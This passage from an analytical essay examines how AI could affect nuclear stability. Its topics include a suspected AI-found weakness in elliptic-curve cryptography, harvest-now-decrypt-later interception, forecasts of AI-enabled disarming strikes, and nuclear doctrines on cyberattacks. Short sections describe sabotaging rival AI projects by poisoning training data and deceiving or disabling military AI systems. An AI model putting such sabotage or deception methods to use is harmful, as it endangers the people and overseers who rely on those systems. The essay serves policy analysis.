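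The suspicion about elliptic curves comes from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read this as a sign that 256-bit curves may be broken. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, one of these curves. However, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance never describes the listed methods as broken or weakened. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy, so outsiders are relying on hints.

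Longer keys could be safe even if the suspicion is right. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and on a 384-bit curve about 2¹⁹². Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new method cut these exponents to 80 and 120. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would then need two weeks to break one 256-bit key and about 42 billion years to break one 384-bit key. A rich government could use such an attack to read a few chosen conversations, but it would be too slow for a thief who wanted to empty thousands of bank accounts. It would be consistent with both the official reassurances and Whitehouse's remark about national security. It would also be too slow to help during a crisis that lasted a few days, unless the government had started on the right keys beforehand.

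American military systems seem to be among the least exposed. Matishak and Martin report that no method on the removal list is approved for US national security systems. The NSA wants those systems to use a newer set of algorithms, which keeps AES-256 and replaces the older public-key methods with ML-KEM and ML-DSA (Stern 2026). The most sensitive equipment may use algorithms that the NSA keeps secret.

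China's national public-key standard, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Russia's signature standard allows either 256 or 512 bits. If the weakness affects 256-bit curves in general, it affects SM2 and the 256-bit version of the Russian standard. It is not publicly known whether either country's nuclear forces rely on these standards.

### Reading a message and forging an order

Breaking the key agreement lets an eavesdropper read a message. Sending a false order also requires defeating authentication, the check that a message really comes from its claimed sender. Digital signatures often provide this check, and some rest on the same mathematics as key agreement. A complete break of elliptic-curve cryptography would therefore let an attacker both read and forge messages in any system that uses it for key agreement and signatures.

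Nuclear launch orders have further protection. American crews compare part of the order with sealed codes they already hold, which do not depend on public-key mathematics. An eavesdropper who could read every routine message to a submarine would still not know the right code. Anyone forging an order would also face the second confirmation that the Navy reportedly introduced after the Maine transmitter scare. Decryption would not let an attacker block a genuine order either, because that requires jamming or sabotage. It mainly threatens secrecy, and affects the "always" and "never" requirements only indirectly.

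The most plausible indirect threat is a forged software update. Computers usually check a signature before they install new firmware, the basic software built into a device. Someone who could forge that signature and get the update to the device could plant code that fails on command. The NSA therefore wants operators to give priority to quantum-resistant firmware signatures, which may be difficult or impossible to add after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The agency's notice covers military command and control and weapons equipment. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

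### Traffic recorded today

Forgery works only while the receiver still accepts the old signature scheme, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic for years and decrypt it once a method exists. The NSA believes that adversaries already store traffic for this purpose, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls the practice "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". Upgrading the encryption protects future messages but not those a rival has already recorded.

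The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger. Some secrets will leak if the years they must last plus the years the upgrade will take exceed the years until someone can break the old encryption. President Trump's June 2026 order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the upgrade, but the most important systems must switch by 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. A war plan that must stay secret for 20 years, sent over one of the last links shortly before its upgrade in 2035, would be at risk from any break before about 2055.

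The position of a mobile missile launcher needs to be secret only while the launcher stays there. A rival that decrypts a 2026 message in 2032 learns where the launcher was six years earlier, which does not help to destroy it. Old messages are more useful for learning about things that change slowly, such as how long a force takes to go on alert, where its launchers disperse, and when commanders receive authority to fire. Knowing these practices would make it easier for a rival to interpret what it saw in a later crisis, and perhaps to plan an attack.

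The replacement standards also carry some risk. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest available, but its lattice result lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind both. The review panel recommended using the highest security level available and combining methods with different mathematical foundations. Browsers already pair ML-KEM with an older algorithm, but if that algorithm is a weakened elliptic curve, the pair is only about as strong as ML-KEM alone.

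A military can avoid public-key cryptography by delivering shared keys by hand. No advance in AI would expose such keys, but any clerk or courier who handles them could sell them, as happened in the US Navy.

### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow Navy radio specialist, and later his own brother and son. They supplied lists of the daily keys for the Navy's cipher machines, and manuals for the machines. North Korea had captured the American spy ship Pueblo in January 1968 with cipher machines aboard, and historians suspect that the Soviets used these machines with Walker's keys. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said that Moscow had deciphered more than a million messages.

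The ring lasted until 1985 and was discovered because Walker's former wife told the FBI, not because the Navy noticed that the Soviets knew too much. Even a great power can therefore go about 17 years without realising that a rival is reading its messages.

John Lehman, the Navy secretary at the time, thought Walker's leak could have been as damaging in a war as Allied code-breaking was to Germany. In peacetime it probably helped the Soviets understand how easily American forces could track their submarines, and Soviet submarines became much quieter. The Soviets also had other help, including advanced machine tools bought from Japanese and Norwegian companies, so it is uncertain how much the leak contributed.

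The ring did not overturn the nuclear balance. There is no public evidence that Moscow used the messages to find American missile submarines on patrol. Those submarines rarely transmit, and only the crew knows the boat's exact position, so reading the Navy's messages to them would not reveal their location. There is also no public evidence that the Soviets could forge a launch order or that reading the messages made them bolder in a crisis.

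Reading the Navy's messages did not reliably calm Moscow either. From 1981 the KGB ran a worldwide search for signs that the United States was planning a nuclear first strike. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, the Soviets put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Naval messages would also have shown little of what NATO's headquarters was planning, so better access might have calmed Moscow. But the episode suggests that a government that already expects the worst may not be reassured by reading large numbers of routine messages.

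### Two effects on a first strike

Reading a rival's messages affects two of the things a frightened government would weigh: the chance that the rival is about to attack (p) and the damage the government should expect if it strikes first (S).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government in a crisis thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will attack. It can read enough of the rival's traffic to notice real preparations 80 per cent of the time, but it mistakes harmless traffic for preparations 10 per cent of the time. Its estimate falls to about 9 per cent if it sees nothing alarming and rises to about 77 per cent if it does. A government with a peaceful rival would therefore usually be reassured, but one time in ten it would wrongly conclude that an attack was likely.

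Suppose that the rival has 100 mobile missiles and that the government can destroy 90 per cent of those it can find. With ordinary intelligence it finds 20, and 82 missiles survive a first strike. With decrypted messages it finds 80, and only 28 survive. If damage rose in proportion to the number of missiles, S would fall from 82 to 28 per cent of the damage from being struck first, and the value of p above which striking first looks better would also fall from 82 to 28 per cent. The false alarm that raised p to 77 per cent would therefore make striking first look better only if the government had the locations from decrypted messages.

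Actual damage would not fall in proportion, because 28 nuclear missiles would be enough to ruin a country. The government could also make concessions instead of striking. The danger would be greatest for a state that had few missiles and relied on launchers reporting their positions by radio, and much lower for a state with submarines at sea.

Both effects appeared during the Cold War. In the 1970s the United States secretly tapped a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk. *The Admirals' Advantage* (2005), by the historians Christopher Ford and David Rosenberg, describes how secret sources convinced American officers that the Soviet navy meant to keep its missile submarines in protected waters near home and guard them with much of its fleet. This could have been reassuring, since it showed that Moscow mainly wanted to keep its ability to retaliate. But the US Navy responded with plans to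 hunt those submarines early in a conventional war, and critics warned that this could push Moscow to use its missiles before it lost them.

### Suspecting that one's own codes are broken

A rival who decrypts recorded signals leaves no traces, whereas a network intruder may. The victim has to infer the break from what the rival seems to know, and governments tend to trust their codes. In the Second World War, Admiral Karl Dönitz repeatedly asked whether the Allies were reading messages to German submarines, and his experts repeatedly assured him that the Enigma cipher was secure. A state that does not know its codes are broken acts as if its secrets were safe, and Gartzke and Lindsay worry about this kind of hidden disadvantage.

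States would also use code-breaking differently from an exploit. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a state has more reason to save an exploit if using it would reveal it. Reading messages reveals nothing unless the reader acts carelessly on them, so a state that can break codes should do so all the time, including in quiet years. Code-breaking is therefore less likely than a single-use exploit to cause a sudden rush to act, though a state could still rush if it learned that its rival was about to change its encryption.

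Public warnings now give every government a reason for suspicion. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of a weakness in elliptic curves and announced it only because AI models could now find it. This is speculation, and Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts against it. But Russian and Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the same, since the NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The warnings also left room for exaggeration. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that mixed messages from government and industry made it hard even for cybersecurity experts to judge how severe the threat was.

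A government that doubts its codes can change its keys, send fewer messages or use cables and couriers instead of radio. These precautions are sensible in peacetime, but in a crisis, sudden radio silence could look like preparation for war to a rival that had been listening. Sending fewer messages would also make it harder for the government to restrain its own commanders, and might tempt it to give them launch authority in advance. Commanders who feared forged messages might demand extra confirmation, which would make an unwanted launch less likely but could delay a genuine order.

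Moving to new encryption well before a crisis avoids most of these problems. The American post-quantum standards are public, so Russia and China could use them too. They may not want to, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened an earlier American standard.

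## Forecasts of whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal

Hacking a command system or reading a rival's messages does not disarm the rival unless the attacker can also destroy or stop its missiles. Several analysts have studied whether AI could make disarming a rival possible by the 2030s or by 2040. They largely agree about what the attacker would have to do, but disagree about how much AI would lower the cost and whether defenders could adapt in time.

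### What a disarming attack must achieve

As Pimpale (2026) explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a disarming attack would need several things to go right within minutes of each other. Cyber operations could help with some of these much more than others.

| Task | Main difficulty | What cyber operations could add |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt launch on warning | The victim may fire before the warheads land | Delay warnings and orders, or make leaders doubt them |
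| Destroy submarines at sea | They are very hard to find, and one can carry up to 200 warheads | Steal patrol plans or disrupt radio orders |
| Destroy mobile launchers | They move and hide | Read their messages, or hack phones and cameras nearby |
| Destroy silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | Little, unless someone sabotaged the missiles years before |
| Stop surviving missiles | Interceptors are few, and decoys are cheap | Slow the retaliation so that fewer missiles arrive at once |

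The attacker's leaders would also have to be willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Hacking could help an attacker most in defeating launch on warning, because a delay at any point between the first warning and the firing of the missiles might be enough. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and respond, so hackers would have to delay them by about 15 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive within about 10 minutes, which may be too fast for launch on warning even without hacking.

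In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale judges that AI would help most directly with the cyber part of this task, because it is almost entirely a software and intelligence problem. But success in this part is also the hardest to guarantee. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime most feasible, when only a few submarines are hard to find. A clumsy intrusion could ruin that plan, because a victim that noticed it might send its submarines to sea and its launchers out of their garrisons.

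### The case that a large AI lead could make it possible

Pimpale's argument is mainly about the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, one side can always add missiles for less than the other spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, mostly by automating design, testing, paperwork and management.

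The evidence comes partly from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on building and launching rockets. Even if AI made all the research, development and administration free, the total cost would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale responds that the price of parts also includes a lot of office work. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its physical components may cost a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible, but a tenfold cut would require them throughout the supply chain.

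Cheaper engineering could let a state build systems it cannot afford now. Radar satellites might detect the faint wake of a moving submarine, and laser satellites might see one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles that survived an attack. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack. The United States is already working on radar satellites and on space-based interceptors, under its Golden Dome programme.

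Today's defences fall far short of this. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. If the United States fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage only 11 missiles, and the chance that at least one got through would still be more than one in three.

Pimpale expects a state to need two to five years to build all this once its AI lead is large enough, but puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A rival seven months behind would have equally good AI engineers for most of that time, so the forecast depends on the lead growing. Pimpale thinks it could, because better AI speeds up AI research and governments may stop secrets from leaking between laboratories. Factories, rocket launches and experiments are more likely to slow the work than AI's own progress. The longer essay forecast that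 AI would handle tasks lasting several days only in the early 2030s, but models were already completing AISI's long simulated attacks in 2026.

### The case that it probably will not

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. They argue that an attacker must find every weapon, while a defender only has to make the attacker doubt it can. They made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published in March 2026.

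Submarines give defenders their best chance of keeping some weapons safe from a first strike. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and the ocean is vast and getting noisier as shipping grows. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. A defender could also mislead trackers by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

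Mobile launchers are easier to find, but an attacker also has to hit them before they drive away. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a model of this problem developed at RAND, an American research organisation. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, but only about 13 after three. In the model, an attacker needs three large submarine-launched warheads to cover one launcher after a ten-minute flight, but only one or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby.

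AI can spot a mobile launcher sooner, but it does not shorten the missile's flight, and the launcher can keep moving during that time. Unless the missile can receive updated positions on the way, the attacker would want weapons close to the launchers, where the defender would probably notice them. The defender also has cheap remedies. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it might be in when the missile arrives, and decoys or netting over roads would add to the attacker's uncertainty.

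Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, is more impressed by the new tracking methods. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he argues that AI combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space can now track targets that used to survive by moving. He compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers give customers a discount for using. From speed, location and braking, an insurer can learn a customer's habits and tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

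The 2026 attack on Khamenei shows that such tracking can work, since hacked traffic cameras revealed where bodyguards parked. Missile crews are harder to follow than motorists, though, because an army can ban phones and vary its routes. Bracken writes that rivals soon copy or counter any technological advantage, but he still expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous than the past.

An attacker that disrupts command systems would still need to find the weapons. Winter-Levy's view, which is close to Acton's "pause button", is that hacking could give an attacker more time to hunt submarines and launchers. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, so cutting their communications might delay retaliation without preventing it.

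Missile defence has to stop the weapons that the attack misses. Suppose, for illustration, that ten missiles survive with ten warheads each. A defence that stopped 95 per cent of the warheads would let five through on average. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 100, it would have to stop each one about 99.9 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy notes that most academics would regard five destroyed cities as a failure, while US policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile. A leader who agreed with the academics would need far better technology before attacking. Lalwani doubts that any president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

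They accept that speed is the weakest point in their case. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensors would have made a century of ordinary progress, and the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the same difficulty. Construction of the first of these submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A navy could not redesign its fleet in a few years, but it could use decoys, jam sensors or keep its submarines in protected waters.

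### Why belief may matter first

Geist and Lohn argued that a system for tracking launchers can cause trouble as soon as a rival believes in it, even if it does not work. They also argued that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that fully works. A rival that is unsure how good the system is, or whether its owner would use it, might concede too much in a crisis or decide that waiting is too risky, as in the earlier pre-emption arithmetic.

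Pimpale expects a worried state to build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning and threaten its rival's satellites. Each step could help it retaliate but also add to the risk. Winter-Levy adds that driving launchers faster, to make them harder to hit, would make accidents more likely.

Some of these changes are already visible. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and a Chinese military document now describes launching on warning. Fear of AI is at most one of several reasons for these changes.

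A rival can see some preparations to disable its arsenal more easily than others. Seeing factories, satellites and thousands of underwater drones being built would give it time to respond. But if a state used AI to get much more out of intelligence it already collected, the rival would see no change, and might miss a real breakthrough or suspect one that had never happened.

A worried state might also automate its nuclear forces, and the survey experiments on automated threats suggest why it might hope to gain from this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, sets out a framework in which the risks a government takes with nuclear AI depend on both its beliefs about the technology and actual progress. So far there is little public sign of a rush to automate. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American defence analysts,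 argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities as well as risks. In their 2026 review of that argument, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, they found that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in planning, intelligence and office work. Work on nuclear AI had continued in some areas, including the cybersecurity of command systems.

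### Sabotaging a rival's AI projects

Instead of protecting its missiles, a state could attack the AI project that threatens them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if a state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and propose it as a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They are mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

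Hacking would be an obvious method of sabotage, since it could corrupt a training run without killing anyone. Pimpale also lists poisoning the training data and disrupting the supply of chips, but thinks sabotage would work only before the lead became large. Bombing data centres would probably start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere belief that AI will bring domination gives rivals a reason for preventive war, particularly if the leading state cannot credibly promise restraint.

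Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat would deter anyone reliably. Arnold (2025) objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot easily observe each other's progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds in *Refining MAIM* that nobody has defined clear red lines and that sabotage may not stop a project.

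The observation problem is serious because the saboteur has to act on an estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that one large AI project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and that a rival's spies recognise 80 per cent of these but wrongly suspect 20 per cent of the others. If the rival sabotaged every project it suspected, only about 31 per cent of its attacks would hit real bids, and the rest would hit ordinary research. A state considering nuclear retaliation, by contrast, can wait for an explosion on its own territory.

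Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into a stable arrangement. That is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it does not help a government tell which projects are dangerous, and guessing wrong in a crisis could make things much worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

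### Attacks on military AI

The more a military relies on AI, the more an opponent gains by deceiving or disabling that AI. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026), written for the British Foreign Office, analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI systems used by armed forces or critical infrastructure.

The study found that a suspected weakness alone could make British defence less credible to enemies and allies. It also found that operators may struggle to distinguish an attack from an ordinary malfunction, since AI models can fail in odd ways without being attacked. Acton's example of a worn-out part raises the same problem. Groups other than governments can also attack AI systems, which makes it harder to know whom to blame. Where conventional and nuclear forces share communications, an attack on an AI system used for conventional operations could accidentally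 spread to nuclear systems. RAND recommends that governments prepare fallback systems, agree on ways to communicate with rivals and review serious incidents.

Attacks on AI could sometimes be stabilising, although all five of the study's main findings describe dangers. Geist and Lohn pointed out that a state confident it could fool its rival's tracking system would have less reason to fear for its launchers. The danger is greater when a state uses AI to detect an attack, because an opponent that thinks it can fool the warning system may be tempted to strike.

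### How earlier forecasts have fared

Geist and Lohn's study, which looks ahead to 2040, drew on three workshops in 2017 with experts on AI and nuclear weapons. The participants agreed that AI could seriously damage strategic stability but disagreed about how. At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the enemy would be able to trick the system.

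The study's middle case, AI that surpasses people at many complex tasks but still makes mistakes, had largely arrived by 2026, earlier than predicted. AI systems also help to plan real military operations, and researchers have tested language models as crisis advisers. The study predicted that officials would trust such advice more as AI performed well elsewhere. That may be happening in conventional planning, but there is no public evidence that any government relies on AI to decide when to use nuclear weapons. There is also no public evidence that any state can track all of a rival's mobile launchers, which was the study's main example.

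The study also discussed hacking mainly as a way to attack AI systems and did not anticipate that AI agents would do the hacking themselves, as they now do. The participants could hardly have been expected to foresee this in 2017, but the omission shows that a careful exercise can leave out a development that later matters a great deal.

Scenarios are most useful for finding problems that planners can check. RAND's calculation about moving launchers depends on speeds and distances and will stay roughly right whoever builds the best AI, but Pimpale's dates depend on guesses about the pace of AI, costs and politics. He describes his analysis as qualitative because much of the information is classified. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If a forecast requires five independent events, each with a 70 per cent chance, all five will happen only about 17 per cent of the time,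 although other routes could lead to the same result.

RAND Europe's five scenarios illustrate how attacks on military AI could go wrong, but they cannot show how often this would happen. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials and experts, and none said they could confidently predict how AI would change international security.

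## What nuclear states say and have agreed about attacks on command systems

If an attacker tried to disable a nuclear arsenal, the outcome would depend partly on what the victim treats as grounds for nuclear use. Four governments have published policies that bear on this, but the relevant passages don't mention cyberattacks, so rivals have to guess whether a cyberattack would count.

| State | Relevant policy | Would a cyberattack on a command system count? |
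|---|---|---|
| United States | May consider nuclear use after a "significant" non-nuclear strategic attack (2018) | Possibly, depending on what "significant" means |
| Russia | May use nuclear weapons after actions affecting infrastructure that its nuclear forces need in order to respond (2024) | Yes, read literally |
| North Korea | Will strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system (2022) | Yes, if hacking is an "attack" |
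| China | Will never use nuclear weapons first | No, read literally |

### The United States

The Defense Department's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". These could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, such as attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command systems, or the sensors that warn of an attack. Hacking a warning radar could therefore qualify, as could bombing one. But the review did not define "significant", and it committed the United States to keeping "some ambiguity" about what would bring a nuclear response.

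In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, Acton (2018) thought this was the first time the United States had explicitly made such a threat, and considered the threat a mistake. As with the Fylingdales radar, Russia or China might attack American warning satellites in a conventional war without planning a nuclear strike. Such an attack would almost certainly kill nobody, but a nuclear reply might start a war that killed hundreds of millions. Acton expected Moscow and Beijing to doubt the threat and perhaps attack anyway. The president would then have to start a nuclear war or cast doubt on every other American nuclear threat.

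The counterargument is that a threat this severe can work even if it is hard to believe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russia would gain 5 by disabling a satellite and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A 0.5 per cent chance that the president would carry out the threat would cancel the gain. But the threat only works if Russia considers it before attacking, and the gain might be much larger than 5 in a war that Russia was losing.

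The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped the list of examples and referred more vaguely to "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, described a new review of nuclear-use guidance meant to give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war. Colby said that it was not a broad rethink of strategy like the 2022 review, and the declared policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons has not changed, according to Newsbomb's Greek summary of a *Washington Times* report. More limited options could make the 2018 threat easier to believe, because a president could carry it out with one small weapon. Some members of Congress worry that the new options would make nuclear use seem less alarming in general, according to a Mediafax report citing *NBC News*.

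### Russia

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024), in November 2024. It gives five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is an adversary's "actions" affecting critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". "Actions" could include hacking and jamming as well as bombing. Read literally, the condition requires only that the adversary affect the infrastructure, not disable it, so malware that Russia found before anyone used it might be enough.

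The drafters of Russia's nuclear doctrine may have been thinking mainly of missiles. The doctrine lists ten military risks that nuclear deterrence is supposed to counter, including missile defences and large exercises near Russia's borders, but not hacking. Another of its five conditions for nuclear use is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia. False data from a hacker might look reliable, and the doctrine does not explain how officials would check it.

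The 2024 text lowered the bar for nuclear use after a conventional attack. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", whereas the new one requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The 2020 version already had a similar clause on infrastructure, which Ukrainian attacks have since tested to some extent. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 they struck nuclear-capable bombers at several air bases. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. The attacks came nowhere near preventing Russian retaliation, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to fear a disarming strike. But they show that an attack on nuclear infrastructure does not automatically bring the response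 that the doctrine permits. The doctrine leaves the decision to the president and makes uncertainty about Russia's response one of its principles.

### North Korea

North Korea's law of September 2022 goes further. It promises a nuclear strike, instead of reserving the right to one, if an attack by hostile forces places the command system "in danger", even if the attack does not destroy it. A separate provision on pre-emptive strikes covers a "nuclear or non-nuclear attack" on the leadership, as DW reported. Chad O'Carroll, who founded the website NK News, called the conditions "vague and ambiguous" in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. He guessed that they were meant to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over a much wider range of actions.

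*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by the North Korea website 38 North, interprets North Korea's nuclear law as describing an order prepared in advance, which commanders would carry out if an attack killed Kim Jong Un or left him unable to command. On this reading, the main purpose is to persuade South Korea and the United States that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. The law probably does not describe a machine that launches by itself. It also creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to the launch.

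This arrangement would be dangerous if someone hacked the communications. Commanders who lost contact with Kim would have to work out whether he was dead, and the failure of the phone system near Ali Khamenei's compound just before his death gives them a reason to assume that he was. If Kim doubted that the prepared order would get through, he would also be under pressure to use his weapons early.

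North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the text online in November (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). Article 89 lets Kim delegate authority to use nuclear weapons to the nuclear forces command, according to Bulin in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*. In 2022, 38 North found nothing in the law about passing launch authority to anyone else, so this looks like a step towards delegation. Bulin thinks the change was probably a response to the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January and the killing of Khamenei in February. The timing fits, but the "automatic" provision predates both events by more than three years.

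*North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and notes that its exercises include authenticating orders. North Korea may therefore have a working version of the system that the law describes, though outsiders can't tell how reliable it is.

### China

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Read literally, this promise rules out nuclear retaliation for any cyberattack, however damaging. The Chinese government says it opposes a cyber arms race and is itself a victim of hacking, but it has not publicly threatened a nuclear response to hacking.

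The Pentagon doubts that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is unconditional. In its 2023 report on China's military, it judged that Chinese strategy probably includes considering a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened the survival of China's nuclear forces or their command system. This is a rival's assessment, and China rejects such claims. Hacking could also lead China to break its promise by mistake. Launching on warning is compatible with no first use if enemy missiles are really on the way. But if China launched on a false warning produced by a hacker or a faulty sensor, it would be using nuclear weapons first while believing that it was retaliating.

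### What governments have agreed

The most relevant agreement dates from 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. It gives a government that finds an intruder a reason to ask questions before acting, but it does not forbid interference. It has no expiry date, and China is not a party. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites and other means the other side used to check compliance. It expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

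More recent statements concern AI. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls this an important beginning, but it is not binding, and in 2025 it was unclear whether later administrations would follow through. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" could extend that commitment to software that interprets warning data. A draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI had similar language, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons.

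Even full compliance with the Biden-Xi statement would not protect against hacking. If a president ordered a launch because someone had planted false data in a warning system, a human would still have made the decision, as the statement calls for.

It is also unclear how much AI nuclear command systems already use. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into them. A year later Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Kimball gave no examples, and Scharre and Depp found in 2026 that the Pentagon was more interested in other uses of AI. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a nuclear command system, since many ordinary networks feed into one.

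In 2021 UN member states endorsed by consensus 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, which a group of experts had drawn up in 2015. Under one of them, states should not damage critical infrastructure that provides services to the public. This norm does not clearly protect missile-warning networks or prohibit intrusions that only prepare for damage. In July 2025 member states agreed to set up a permanent UN forum to continue the discussions.

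Talks between the nuclear powers have produced little on this subject. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that nuclear states had not held sustained discussions on how to put the human-control principle into practice, and had no agreed definitions or ways to hold anyone accountable.

### A pledge not to interfere with command systems

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that nuclear powers agree to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent. The two countries promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Lists of command networks would be much harder to exchange, because hackers could use them to find targets.

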